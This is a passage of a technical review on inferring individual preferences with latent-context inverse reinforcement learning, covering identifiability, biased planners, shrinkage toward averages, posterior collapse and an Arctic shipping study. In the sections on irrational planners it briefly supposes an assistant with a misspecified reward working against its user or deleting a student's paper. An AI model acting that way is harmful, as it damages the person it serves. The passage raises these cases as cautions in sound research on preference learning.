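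When people share a reward, their noise levels can be compared. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies several experts who compare trajectories, assuming one reward for everyone and a separate trust parameter for each expert. It proves that the comparisons then determine the reward up to its units and a possible reversal of its sign, and the relative sizes of the trust parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a shared reward with individual noise as the natural extension of maximum-entropy IRL to varied demonstrators. Latent-context IRL lets each person have a different reward, so it needs another assumption to set the scale.

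PEMIRL assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so a careless person will seem to have weak preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a standard model of noisy choice, the inferred reward still ranks that person's possible policies correctly if only the noise level is wrong. However, the inferred strengths of preference can't be compared between people.

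The source of the noise is also unclear. Machine learning researchers usually model a person as valuing some variety in their choices. Economists more often assume that the person has momentary reasons that the observer can't see. Kang proves that, with matching units, the two models predict exactly the same behaviour, but they explain walker A's occasional steep walks differently. In the economists' model, a steep walk may have been the best choice that day, for instance because a friend lived at the top of the hill.

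### What else can the context absorb?

PEMIRL's information term favours contexts that distinguish people by their behaviour, whether the differences come from their preferences or from their foresight, skill, knowledge or circumstances.

**Planning horizon.** Suppose climbing a hill gives a walker a reward of −1 and leads, two steps later, to a view worth 3. The alternative is a flat road worth 0. If the walker's discount factor is 0.9, the hill route is worth −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43, so the walker usually takes it. For a more impatient walker with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.5, the hill route is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so this walker usually takes the flat road. A model that uses 0.9 for both could fit the second walker's choices by reducing the value of the view from 3 to 0.93, which would wrongly imply that this walker cares less about views.

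*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, such as doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that one may be wrong. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors fitted the behaviour, so both the discount factors and the reward were often identifiable in practice. This depended on the experts sharing a reward, a constraint that disappears if a context can change both a person's reward and their discount factor. A study of human planning depth, described later, tests whether a latent context can pick up such differences.

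A person's skill may vary between states. For example, they may be steady on pavements and clumsy on ice. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), a preprint with only preliminary results, models this by letting the precision of a person's choices vary from state to state. In each state, the model multiplies the reward by the precision, and behaviour depends only on the product. A low product on icy paths could mean that the person doesn't care about the paths or can't control where they walk. Lerner notes that reward and precision are redundant unless several people share the same reward.

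**Beliefs and circumstances.** A walker who wrongly believes the steep path is closed will avoid it, just as one who hates hills would. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that when the recorded state leaves something out, a learned reward can include the effects of people's beliefs, their constraints and how they came to be in the data. Rawat and Rust explain why this is easy to miss. In a standard decision problem, one action is usually best in each state, so an optimal person who faced the same state twice would do the same thing. When a person's choices vary in the same recorded state, economists interpret the apparent randomness as a sign that the person saw more than the observer did.

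*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. All the doctors want the same thing, and they always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. Every decision is correct. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. A latent-context model might instead infer that some doctors prefer treatment A.

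Benac and colleagues developed a method to estimate how much information could be missing. It first fits one reward to everybody's recorded data. It then keeps that reward fixed and searches for the smallest adjustment to each trajectory's reward that would make the actions nearly optimal. In tests on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive-care records, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information and separated trajectories by their hidden circumstances.

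Each adjustment is a set of numbers that the reward takes as an extra input, like PEMIRL's context. The same kind of input therefore represents missing facts in one method and different goals in the other, and the researcher chooses the interpretation. Benac and colleagues choose theirs because they trust the doctors' expertise. Because the scale of a context is arbitrary, they also fix how the numbers enter the reward and keep the choice noise constant across comparisons.

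Records that identify both the doctor and the patient could help separate a doctor's preferences from the effects of a patient's condition. If a doctor favours treatment A across different patients, the choice is more likely to reflect taste or habit. If different doctors choose A for the same patient, the patient's condition is probably the reason. The two explanations still can't be told apart if certain doctors see only patients with low blood pressure.

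People often don't know what they like until they have tried it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a new user of a film service who watches several genres before settling on thrillers. A context estimated from the first few films would reflect the user trying out genres rather than their taste.

What an observer can eventually learn about a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner just by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. But no method can reliably recover how much better that choice is than the others. Once someone watches only thrillers, their choices look the same whether they quite like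 comedies or hate them.

The second learner remains noisy, and its choice probabilities settle into the pattern that the maximum-entropy model assumes. An observer can then recover how strongly the person prefers each option by counting how often they choose it, provided that the noise level and the sum of the rewards are fixed in advance. If the person occasionally chooses a comedy, for example, the frequency of those choices shows how much they like comedies. For a latent-context model, this suggests inferring m from a person's later demonstrations, or including their experience in the state.

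### Can behaviour separate irrationality from preference?

All these results assume that the researcher knows roughly how people turn their preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's foresight, biases and mistakes. The researcher observes only the policy, p(R).

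Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner connects them. Suppose walker A always took the flat route. These pairs would all predict A's behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | An assistant maximising this reward would |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what A does | Zero for everything | Have no reason to do anything in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever A does, 0 for anything else | Copy A, including A's mistakes |
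| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever A does, 0 for anything else | Do anything except what A does |
| Plans as A really does, but for the opposite of its reward | The negative of A's true reward | Work against A |

Observing A in more environments helps with the ambiguities that Cao and colleagues studied, but not with this one, because each pair can be extended to match whatever A does next. Acting cautiously doesn't protect an assistant either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

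Scientists normally prefer the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that produces A's policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table add only a few lines to a program for the policy, which makes them nearly as simple as possible. The fourth adds two minus signs to the true pair.

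They then argue that a reasonable description of a person is probably more complex than these, because it would have to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The behaviour alone doesn't contain these judgements, so a reasonable description has to add them.

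Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. If something like goals and planning in the brain produces the behaviour, a reasonable description may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also prove too much, because similar reasoning applies to physics. A physicist could describe the universe with no initial conditions and a single law that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

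This objection does not solve the problem of the negated reward. Two minus signs barely change a program's length, so simplicity provides very little evidence about whether A seeks the flat route or is trying and failing to avoid it. The same ambiguity appears in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, where reversing the reward and every expert's trust parameter leaves all the predictions unchanged.

A model can still predict behaviour using any of the pairs, since they all make the same predictions. The choice of pair matters when an assistant is supposed to help A do better than A would alone, because the assistant then has to identify which of A's actions are mistakes.

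### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which they can't get from observation. PEMIRL makes the strong assumption that everybody plans in the same nearly optimal way and that people differ only in their rewards. Weaker assumptions may be enough. Armstrong argues in a later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, that simple ones can single out a reasonable reward function. For instance, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the negated reward.

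Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They begin with a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Noisy choice doesn't explain this well, because the student's error is systematic. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. If the behaviour is attributed to a craving for immediate rewards, the inferred reward might imply that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

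Their method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. To rule out the negated reward, it also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows the reward in some of the tasks. A neural network learns to imitate the person's planning, and the method then searches for the reward that would make the network produce the observed behaviour.

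Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, in a grid with good and bad locations. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, which reduced performance by much more than learning the planner improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

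*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming rationality can give a worse estimate of a person's preferences than ignoring their behaviour altogether, while a correct model of their bias can extract extra information from that behaviour. For example, a rational walker might take the same path past a cliff whether a fall would be bad or terrible, but an overcautious walker might keep farther away the worse the fall would be. The overcautious walker's path would then reveal more about how much they fear a fall.

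A wrong assumption about how people choose does more harm in some models than in others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in this assumption. A standard model of noisy choice tolerates many kinds of error, and the maximum causal entropy model falls in between.

For latent-context IRL, the most practical of these ideas may be to use some tasks with known rewards. A researcher could pay each walker to reach a target quickly, estimate that person's choice noise and planning horizon from the results, and hold both fixed while the encoder infers the person's tastes from ordinary walks. This assumes that the payment is the walker's main motive and that the walker plans paid and unpaid walks in the same way. Shah and colleagues call their version of the second assumption strong, because people probably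 have different biases in different tasks.

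## What goes wrong when each person gives few demonstrations?

The results on identifiability assume unlimited data, but a new person usually gives only a few demonstrations, such as the three voyages per test ship in the Arctic study. The model may then infer a reward function too close to the population average. The demonstrations may also leave out situations that would reveal the person's preferences. In training, the model may learn to ignore the context and assign everyone the same reward function, a failure known as posterior collapse.

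More demonstrations from the same person steadily correct an estimate of their reward function that is too close to the average. They may not help with situations missing from the demonstrations or with posterior collapse, which need different remedies.

### The pull towards the average

Suppose dislike of hills follows a bell curve across the population, with a variance of 1. Each walk gives a noisy reading of a walker's dislike, with a variance of 4, because the route also depends on the weather, the walker's mood and so on. If the average of a walker's n readings differs from the population's average by d, the best estimate of the walker's true difference is

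estimate = n / (n + 4) × d

The formula weights two sources of information by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. Our knowledge of people in general has a precision of 1, and the n walks together have a precision of n/4. After one walk, the estimate keeps only 20% of the observed difference.

The table follows a walker whose true dislike is 2 units above average, which is more than about 98% of people.

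| Walks | Share of the observed difference kept | Average estimate for this walker | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.45 |

Pulling estimates towards the population average makes them more accurate overall. After four walks, the raw average of a person's readings has an expected squared error of 1, and the pull halves this to 0.5. But typical people get most of the benefit. For someone exactly at the population average, the error falls from 1 to 0.25, while for the walker in the table it rises to 1.25. At this point, the pull increases the expected error for anyone more than 1.73 units from the population average, or about 8% of people. The model also tends to underestimate how much these people differ from everyone else.

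A neural encoder doesn't use this formula, but one that learns to predict contexts from noisy behaviour will learn to pull its estimates toward the population average in a similar way. PEMIRL takes a random sample from the encoder's distribution instead of its centre. In this example, sampling makes the estimates as varied as the population but doubles their expected squared error.

The formula assumes that each walk provides independent evidence, but sixteen walks to the same shop in the same wet week may provide little more evidence than one.

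### Reporting how uncertain the estimate is

A single estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one walker's readings average 2 units above the population after four walks, and another's average 1.25 above after sixteen. The estimate is 1.0 for both, but the 95% range runs from −0.4 to 2.4 for the first walker and from 0.1 to 1.9 for the second. An assistant planning a long route would therefore have more reason to ask the first walker about hills.

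Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep a whole distribution for each person. Instead of demonstrations, they use comparisons, in which a person picks one of two language model responses. Their encoder turns each comparison into a bell curve and multiplies the curves, as Rakelly and colleagues' encoder does. A person's reward is a weighted mix of several shared reward functions, and the weights depend on the centre and width of the combined curve. When the shared functions disagree about a pair of responses, the model moves its prediction towards 50%.

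Lee and colleagues tested the predictions by measuring calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model predicts many choices with 70% confidence, it should be right about 70% of the time. The error fell in three of four settings. On PRISM, a set of real people's conversations with language models, it fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. In the fourth setting, it rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points.

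The comparison model in this test wasn't personalised, so some of the improvement may come from personalising the reward rather than from tracking uncertainty. Good calibration also doesn't show that a model has learned anything about individuals. A pooled model that gives walkers A and B each a 50% chance of taking the flat route is perfectly calibrated across their combined walks.

Multiplying bell curves also has a weakness, because the width of the result depends on the number of curves and their widths, but not on whether they agree. Someone who avoids a hill one day and seeks it out the next gets as narrow a curve as someone who avoids it twice, unless the encoder widens the individual curves.

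Even with a correct distribution, the inferred ranges are less reliable for unusual people. In the hill example, a 90% range contains the true value for 90% of the population, but for the walker 2 units above average, it does so only 63% of the time after four walks. A researcher could check for this by simulating people with known preferences and counting how often the ranges contain the true values, separately for typical and unusual people.

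### Learning about places a person has never been

No number of walks through a flat suburb gives a reading of how someone feels about hills, but other people's walks might help.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a city closing a train line. Planners want to know how each commuter will re-route, but each commuter has used only a small part of the network. The method describes person i's behaviour by the log-odds of each action a against a fixed reference action a₀:

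log( πᵢ(a | s) / πᵢ(a₀ | s) ) = wᵢ · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of k numbers that everyone shares, and wᵢ is a list of k personal weights, or "loadings". The loadings play the role of the latent context. Researchers call such a model "low-rank" because k is much smaller than the number of people or states. It works in three steps:

1. Fit the shared functions and everyone's loadings together, by predicting the recorded actions.
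2. Convert each of the k shared functions into a reward function.
3. Combine those k rewards using each person's loadings.

The conversion is the slow step, and it runs k times regardless of the number of people. With 128 people, the method was up to 13 times as fast as fitting each person separately.

The conversion also needs an assumption, because many rewards fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. Tran and colleagues assume that the average reward of the available actions in each state is known and is the same for everyone. In the experiments it is zero. If a walker enjoys a viewpoint whatever they do there, the model has to assign that reward to the actions that lead there, which can cause errors when the environment changes.

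### Which people have to visit which places?

Suppose people differ in two ways, their attitudes to hills and to traffic, so k is 2. Walker C has loadings of 0.5 for hills and 2 for traffic and has never been to a certain junction. Turning left there has two unknown numbers that are the same for everyone, φ₁ for hills and φ₂ for traffic.

Two other walkers have been there often. One has loadings (1, 0) and log-odds of 1.2 for turning left, so φ₁ is 1.2. The other has loadings (0, 1) and log-odds of −0.5, so φ₂ is −0.5. Walker C's log-odds are then 0.5 × 1.2 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.4, which means a 40% chance of turning left.

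If the second visitor had loadings (2, 0) instead, both visitors would differ from other people only in their attitude to hills. They would confirm that φ₁ is 1.2 but reveal nothing about φ₂, so C's choice would remain unknown even after a thousand more visitors like them.

The people who visit a state must therefore, between them, cover every way in which people differ. Each person must also visit states that reveal all of their own loadings. If C had only ever chosen between hilly and flat streets, nobody could estimate C's loading for traffic. Tran and colleagues combine these requirements in one number, c₀. It is the smallest fraction of any possible error that the data would register:

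c₀ = min over errors Δ of [ Σ d(i, s) × ‖Δ(i, s)‖² / Σ ‖Δ(i, s)‖² ]

Here d(i, s) is the share of the data from person i in state s, Δ(i, s) is the error in that person's log-odds there, and the minimum is taken over errors that fit the low-rank structure. If some such error is nonzero only for person-state pairs with no data, c₀ is zero and the method's guarantee fails. Otherwise, ignoring logarithms and some constants, the bound on the error is proportional to √(k/n) / c₀, where n is the number of observations. If c₀ is halved, keeping the same bound takes four times as much data.

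Tran and colleagues tested this condition by deleting data. In selected states, they removed more and more observations from the people who contributed most to one direction of difference. In matched control states, they removed the same number of observations without targeting those people. After refitting, the error in the targeted direction grew with each round of deletions, and grew more than in the control states. The other directions changed much less. This is good evidence that losing data from particular kinds of people, rather than losing data in general, caused the error.

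### How much does sharing help?

The main tests used three simulations, each with 128 people. In Highway, drivers cared to different degrees about speed, collisions, distance to the next car and lane changes. In FourRooms, agents collected coloured objects. In RecSim, users of a recommender system preferred different topics and tired of each one after several clicks. The table shows how closely each person's inferred rewards correlated with their true ones in states that they had never visited but others had.

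| Correlation in unvisited states | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *500 decisions per person* | | | |
| Low-rank method | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate fits | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four types | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| *100 decisions per person* | | | |
| Low-rank method | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Separate fits | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Four types | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Sharing demonstrations across people helps most when each person gives few. With 100 decisions per driver in Highway, fitting each driver separately did no better than chance in unvisited states, while the low-rank method lost little accuracy. Sorting people into four types worked almost as well in Highway but much worse elsewhere.

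The low-rank method was about as accurate with 8 people as with 128, probably because 8 were enough to cover four preferences. The number of training people mattered more in another test, where Tran and colleagues froze the shared functions and fitted only the loadings of new people, much as a latent-context model estimates only m. Training the shared functions on 128 people instead of 8 raised the correlation for new people by about 0.15.

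The inferred rewards also still worked when the environment changed. In RecSim, the researchers made each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed users into unfamiliar states. The low-rank method's performance stayed roughly level as users spent more time in those states, while two comparison methods lost about 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of users' time spent there.

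All the data were synthetic, and the simulations suited the method. The true rewards were weighted sums of four features, and the researchers set k to four in the main tests and chose weights that covered all four directions. Real people may differ in more ways, some of which may be rare. If only one commuter in a thousand uses a wheelchair, most stations will have few or no wheelchair users.

Tran and colleagues left out PEMIRL because it needs a simulator, so their results don't show which method is better. But PEMIRL's reward network has the same coverage problem. If only people who dislike hills have used a path, the network has to extrapolate to estimate the path's value for someone who likes them, and nothing in the data would reveal a bad estimate.

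### Asking people what matters

Even in familiar places, a few demonstrations may not be enough to tell which features a person cares about when those features vary together. If a demonstrator guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curved path, they may have wanted it to avoid a laptop, stay near a person, or both. The demonstrator could clarify this with a short explanation.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot's state is a list of 19 numbers, including the positions of the arm, the laptop, the table and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks the numbers that matter. During training, the method adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises the reward network if its output changes. The network learns to ignore these numbers, but it can still use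 a number that the language model mistakenly left unmarked if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

In simulation, each of five features had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gave 242 possible preferences. A method that took the instruction as an ordinary input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked poorly when the language model made mistakes.

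In another test, the instructions were vague, such as "Stay away". The language model compared each demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person might have meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time, though this test used only six simple preferences.

Two experts guided a real robot's arm by hand to produce 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The gap between the paths chosen using the learned reward and the best available paths was 45% smaller with masks than without them. But the researchers had assigned those preferences, so the test doesn't show how well people describe their own. A walker might mention hills but forget to mention traffic. The penalty would then push the model to ignore traffic, even if the walker's few demonstrations suggested that it mattered.

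A latent-context model could use the same penalty. The instruction would identify which features matter, and the context would represent how much they matter to each person. This would help with features that vary together, but it wouldn't show how a person trades off hills against distance if they had never faced that choice.

### Separating tastes from circumstances

A person's behaviour may also change with the situation while their preferences stay the same. Someone who doesn't mind a robot passing over a cold stove may want it to keep well away from a hot one. A model that treats these as different preferences has to learn each one separately from even fewer demonstrations.

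The method in *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) first learns how the situation changes the importance of each feature. For example, distance from the stove matters more as the stove heats up. The method then separately learns how much weight the person gives to each of these adjusted features, called "calibrated features". This second step takes less data. In this paper, "context" means the situation, such as the stove's temperature, and not a latent vector.

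The method learns the adjustments by having someone compare two scenes and pick the one where the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. In simulation, it then needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences to match the accuracy of methods that learned everything together. With five to ten such questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. All the methods used the same number of preliminary questions, either 100 or 300.

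Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked 12 people 100 questions each about each of two features. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 questions. The researchers didn't measure whether the resulting rewards were accurate. They used comparisons throughout, and only suggest that the method could work with demonstrations.

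The study also found that the adjustments are partly personal. Six of the twelve participants broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, but the other six held five different views. If a model learned one adjustment from everyone and applied it to a newcomer, the adjustment itself would pull that newcomer towards the average. Learning each person's adjustments avoids this, but 50 questions per feature is a lot to ask of someone who has supplied only a few demonstrations.

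### When the model ignores the context

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, regardless of their demonstrations. The posterior, which is the distribution inferred after seeing the data, becomes the same as the prior, the distribution assumed beforehand. Each person's estimate therefore stays at the population average, even after a hundred demonstrations.

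Most of the direct evidence here comes from variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. VPL infers a person's context from comparisons. Its encoder reads a set of the person's choices and returns a bell curve over m. A shared reward network then scores each response using m, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the person will prefer one to the other. Training maximises

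E[ log P(choices | m) ] − β × KL( q(m | choices) ‖ p(m) )

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty, like the one Rakelly and colleagues used, that keeps the encoder's output close to a standard normal distribution p(m). β sets the size of the penalty. The encoder can avoid the penalty completely by returning p(m) for everyone.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often collapses. To diagnose this, they used a swap test, which reversed every choice in a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, and gave both sets to the encoder. The width of the bell curve stayed the same in both healthy and collapsed models, but its centre changed sign only in the healthy ones and did not change in the collapsed ones. They also counted "active" dimensions,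 meaning those whose centre varied noticeably from user to user.

The penalty can't fully explain the collapse. Kim and Kim tried three values of β, all below 0.0001. With four types of user, VPL collapsed at all three. With two types, it collapsed at the smallest value but not at the next one up. They suggest that noisy choices make the context unreliable early in training, so the reward network learns to ignore it. The network also receives the full text of both responses, which is enough to predict many choices without any information about the user.

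To address this, swap-guided preference learning builds the swap test into training. It penalises the encoder unless reversing a user's choices reverses the centre of the curve. It also reshapes the bell curve into a more flexible distribution, processing the information that a swap reverses separately from the information that a swap leaves unchanged. Finally, it lets the context rescale the reward network's inputs.

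The table shows results for simulated users, whose choices followed scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

| Simulated users | Accuracy: one shared reward | Accuracy: VPL | Accuracy: swap-guided | Active dimensions: VPL | Active dimensions: swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| Four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| Four types, 2–4 comparisons each | 56.9% | 56.9% | 58.1% | 31% | 61% |

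With four types, VPL predicted no better than a single shared reward, as one would expect after a collapse. The swap-guided method avoided collapse and predicted better, but its lead shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2 when each user gave only two to four comparisons.

VPL collapsed less with fewer comparisons but still predicted no better than the shared reward. An active encoder may therefore be recording chance details of a user's choices instead of their tastes. This also seems to have happened in the two-type test, where most of VPL's dimensions were active but accuracy barely improved. Lee and colleagues also found that VPL predicted worse than a shared reward on all three of their datasets. Collapse alone would have made VPL about as accurate as the shared reward, so something else must have gone wrong.

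Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed collapse when each user's comparisons stay on that user's device (*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*). They attribute this to the small amount of data on each device, which lets the penalty outweigh the gain from better predictions. Their method replaces the standard bell curve with a mixture of other users' distributions, and each device learns how much weight to give each of them. It also pulls each user's context towards one of a few prototypes.

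In a test with 20 simulated users, half cared only about helpful responses and half only about harmless ones. Another language model judged the responses. For users left out of training, the helpfulness win rate of a version of VPL adapted to this setting fell from 56% to 49%, while the new method's fell from 65% to 63%. However, Koo and colleagues set the number of prototypes to two, matching the two groups they had created. Real users who fall between prototypes would face the same problem as walkers who fall between types.

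### Does this apply to demonstrations?

These collapse studies used comparisons, so they don't show how often a model trained on demonstrations would collapse. A demonstration may contain more information than a comparison, which gives at most one bit, the answer to a single either-or question. A walk with ten junctions, for example, records ten choices. The more a context improves predictions, the more accuracy a model loses by ignoring it.

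The model may still learn to ignore the context. If nearly everyone avoids mud and follows the pavement, the recorded state predicts most steps, and personal tastes affect only a few. PEMIRL includes its mutual-information term to counter this problem, and did much worse in the shifted maze without it.

The swap-guided remedy is harder to apply to demonstrations. A comparison is easy to reverse because the record includes the rejected option. A recorded walk doesn't include the routes the walker rejected, and walking it backwards wouldn't reveal the opposite tastes. To create a walker with the opposite tastes, a researcher would have to reverse the inferred reward, which may be wrong, and plan new walks from the result.

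The diagnosis transfers more easily. A researcher can exchange two people's contexts and check whether the predictions get worse. For walker A, who takes the flat route 90% of the time, the average log-probability of a walk would be:

| Context used to predict A's walks | Working model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Walker A's | −0.33 | −0.69 |
| Walker B's | −2.08 | −0.69 |

As in the Arctic study, the walks used for scoring must be ones that the encoder hasn't seen.

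## Does a latent context find hidden preferences in real behaviour?

PEMIRL's simulated tests used tasks with built-in differences between demonstrators, so there was always a difference for the context to capture. Real demonstrators may behave differently because they want different things, or only because they face different conditions. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues investigated this in Arctic shipping by comparing PEMIRL with a nearly identical model without a context. The studies of people described below address the more basic question of whether the numbers a model assigns to a person are accurate.

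### Nine seasons of Arctic voyages

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used the radio position signals that cargo ships and tankers broadcast in the Canadian Arctic from July to October of each year between 2016 and 2024. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide and extracted 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels. At each step, a model predicted the ship's next cell from 20 features: five describing ice, wind and waves, six describing the ship's position and destination, and nine fixed facts about the ship.

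None of the 41 test vessels appeared in the training set, and PEMIRL's encoder received three support voyages for each.

The researchers compared three kinds of reward. The first was a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for every ship. The second was a neural network trained with AIRL, also shared by every ship. The third, PEMIRL, used the same kind of network but added a context of eight numbers for each ship.

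| Reward | Log-likelihood per decision | Average probability given to the ship's actual move |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared | −1.852 | 15.7% |
| Nonlinear, shared | −1.441 | 23.7% |
| Nonlinear, with a context | −1.621 | 19.8% |

The probabilities are geometric averages, and each ship counts equally. PEMIRL's likelihood is 26% better than the linear model's, and its nonlinear reward accounts for all of that advantage. The shared nonlinear reward improved the likelihood by 51% without any context, and adding the context then reduced it by 16.5%. A researcher who compared only PEMIRL and the linear model would probably credit the context for the improvement.

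The linear model also couldn't use the nine facts about a ship to predict which way it would go. These facts don't change during a voyage, so in a linear reward they add the same amount to every step. A neural network can combine these facts with ice thickness, so thick ice can matter more for some ships than for others. Much of the apparent personalisation may need only this ability to combine observed facts.

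The three models ranked in the same order when every decision counted equally, when the test voyages came from later months, and when the support voyages were each ship's earliest. The two nonlinear models also ranked in the same order in the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, where the nonlinear reward improved on the linear one by 8.5% and adding the context made the result 12.8% worse. The Gulf comparison used only one training run and had no weather data.

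### What did the context represent?

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found that the model used the context, so the failure wasn't due to the model ignoring it. The context varied from ship to ship, and changing it alone altered the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action did.

A linear regression then predicted the nine facts about each ship from its context, explaining 63% of their variation (R² = 0.63). The shared reward already received these facts directly, so the part of the context that encodes them added nothing new.

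In an experiment planned in advance, the researchers removed the nine facts from the data, thinking the context might make up for them. It did not, and PEMIRL's likelihood was still about 17% worse than the shared model's. The R² fell to 0.14, which suggests that the encoder had mostly been copying the facts from the support voyages. If the researchers fitted and scored the regression on the same 41 ships, even 0.14 may mean nothing, because eight random numbers would give an R² of about 0.20.

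However, this was a weak test of whether a context can recover missing information. Removing the facts did not make the shared model any worse, so they had not been helping it predict routes, and the context had no useful information to recover.

### Do the ships really differ?

Differences between vessels explained 33% of the variation in measures such as speed, turning and straightness of route. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also divided the variance between vessels by the variance among each vessel's own voyages. The ratio was 2.47 for speed but at most 0.38 for the two measures of route shape, which means the vessels followed similar paths at different speeds.

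Most of the difference came from where the ships were going. Grouping voyages by starting point and destination gave an overall ratio of 2.45, while grouping them by vessel gave 0.83. In a set of 330 voyages on 82 routes, subtracting each route's average lowered the ratio between vessels from 1.03 to 0.23 across all the measures, and from 3.66 to 0.44 for speed alone. Ice probably explains part of this, since ships cross the same water more slowly when it is frozen.

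The adjustment may also remove real preferences. This subset had only about four voyages per route, so if one vessel made most of them, the route's average mostly reflected that vessel's behaviour. A ship's destination usually depends on its cargo, but a person's destination is often a preference. Someone who walks to the park every day probably likes the park, and subtracting the average for walks to the park would hide this.

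### Checking before adding a context

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues turned this analysis into a diagnostic for deciding whether a latent context is worth trying:

1. Measure how much demonstrators differ from one another, compared with how much each one varies.
2. Find which aspects of behaviour differ.
3. Measure the differences again after adjusting for the observed conditions, such as route and weather.
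4. If large differences remain, try a latent context. If they mostly disappear, start with a shared reward that is as flexible as the context model's.
5. If you do train a context, check whether it affects the reward and whether it only repeats observed facts.

Walkers A and B would pass this test because they walk between the same two places in the same weather. After adjusting for those conditions, they would still take the flat route 90% and 10% of the time. If A lived in a flat suburb and B on a hillside, the adjustment could remove much of the difference, and a context would be harder to justify.

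Passing the test doesn't show that the remaining differences are preferences, because they may come from skill, habit or something missing from the data. The researchers devised the test after their main experiments. They did not try it on a dataset where a context was known to help, so nobody knows how often it gives the right answer.

### Would the method have found hidden preferences?

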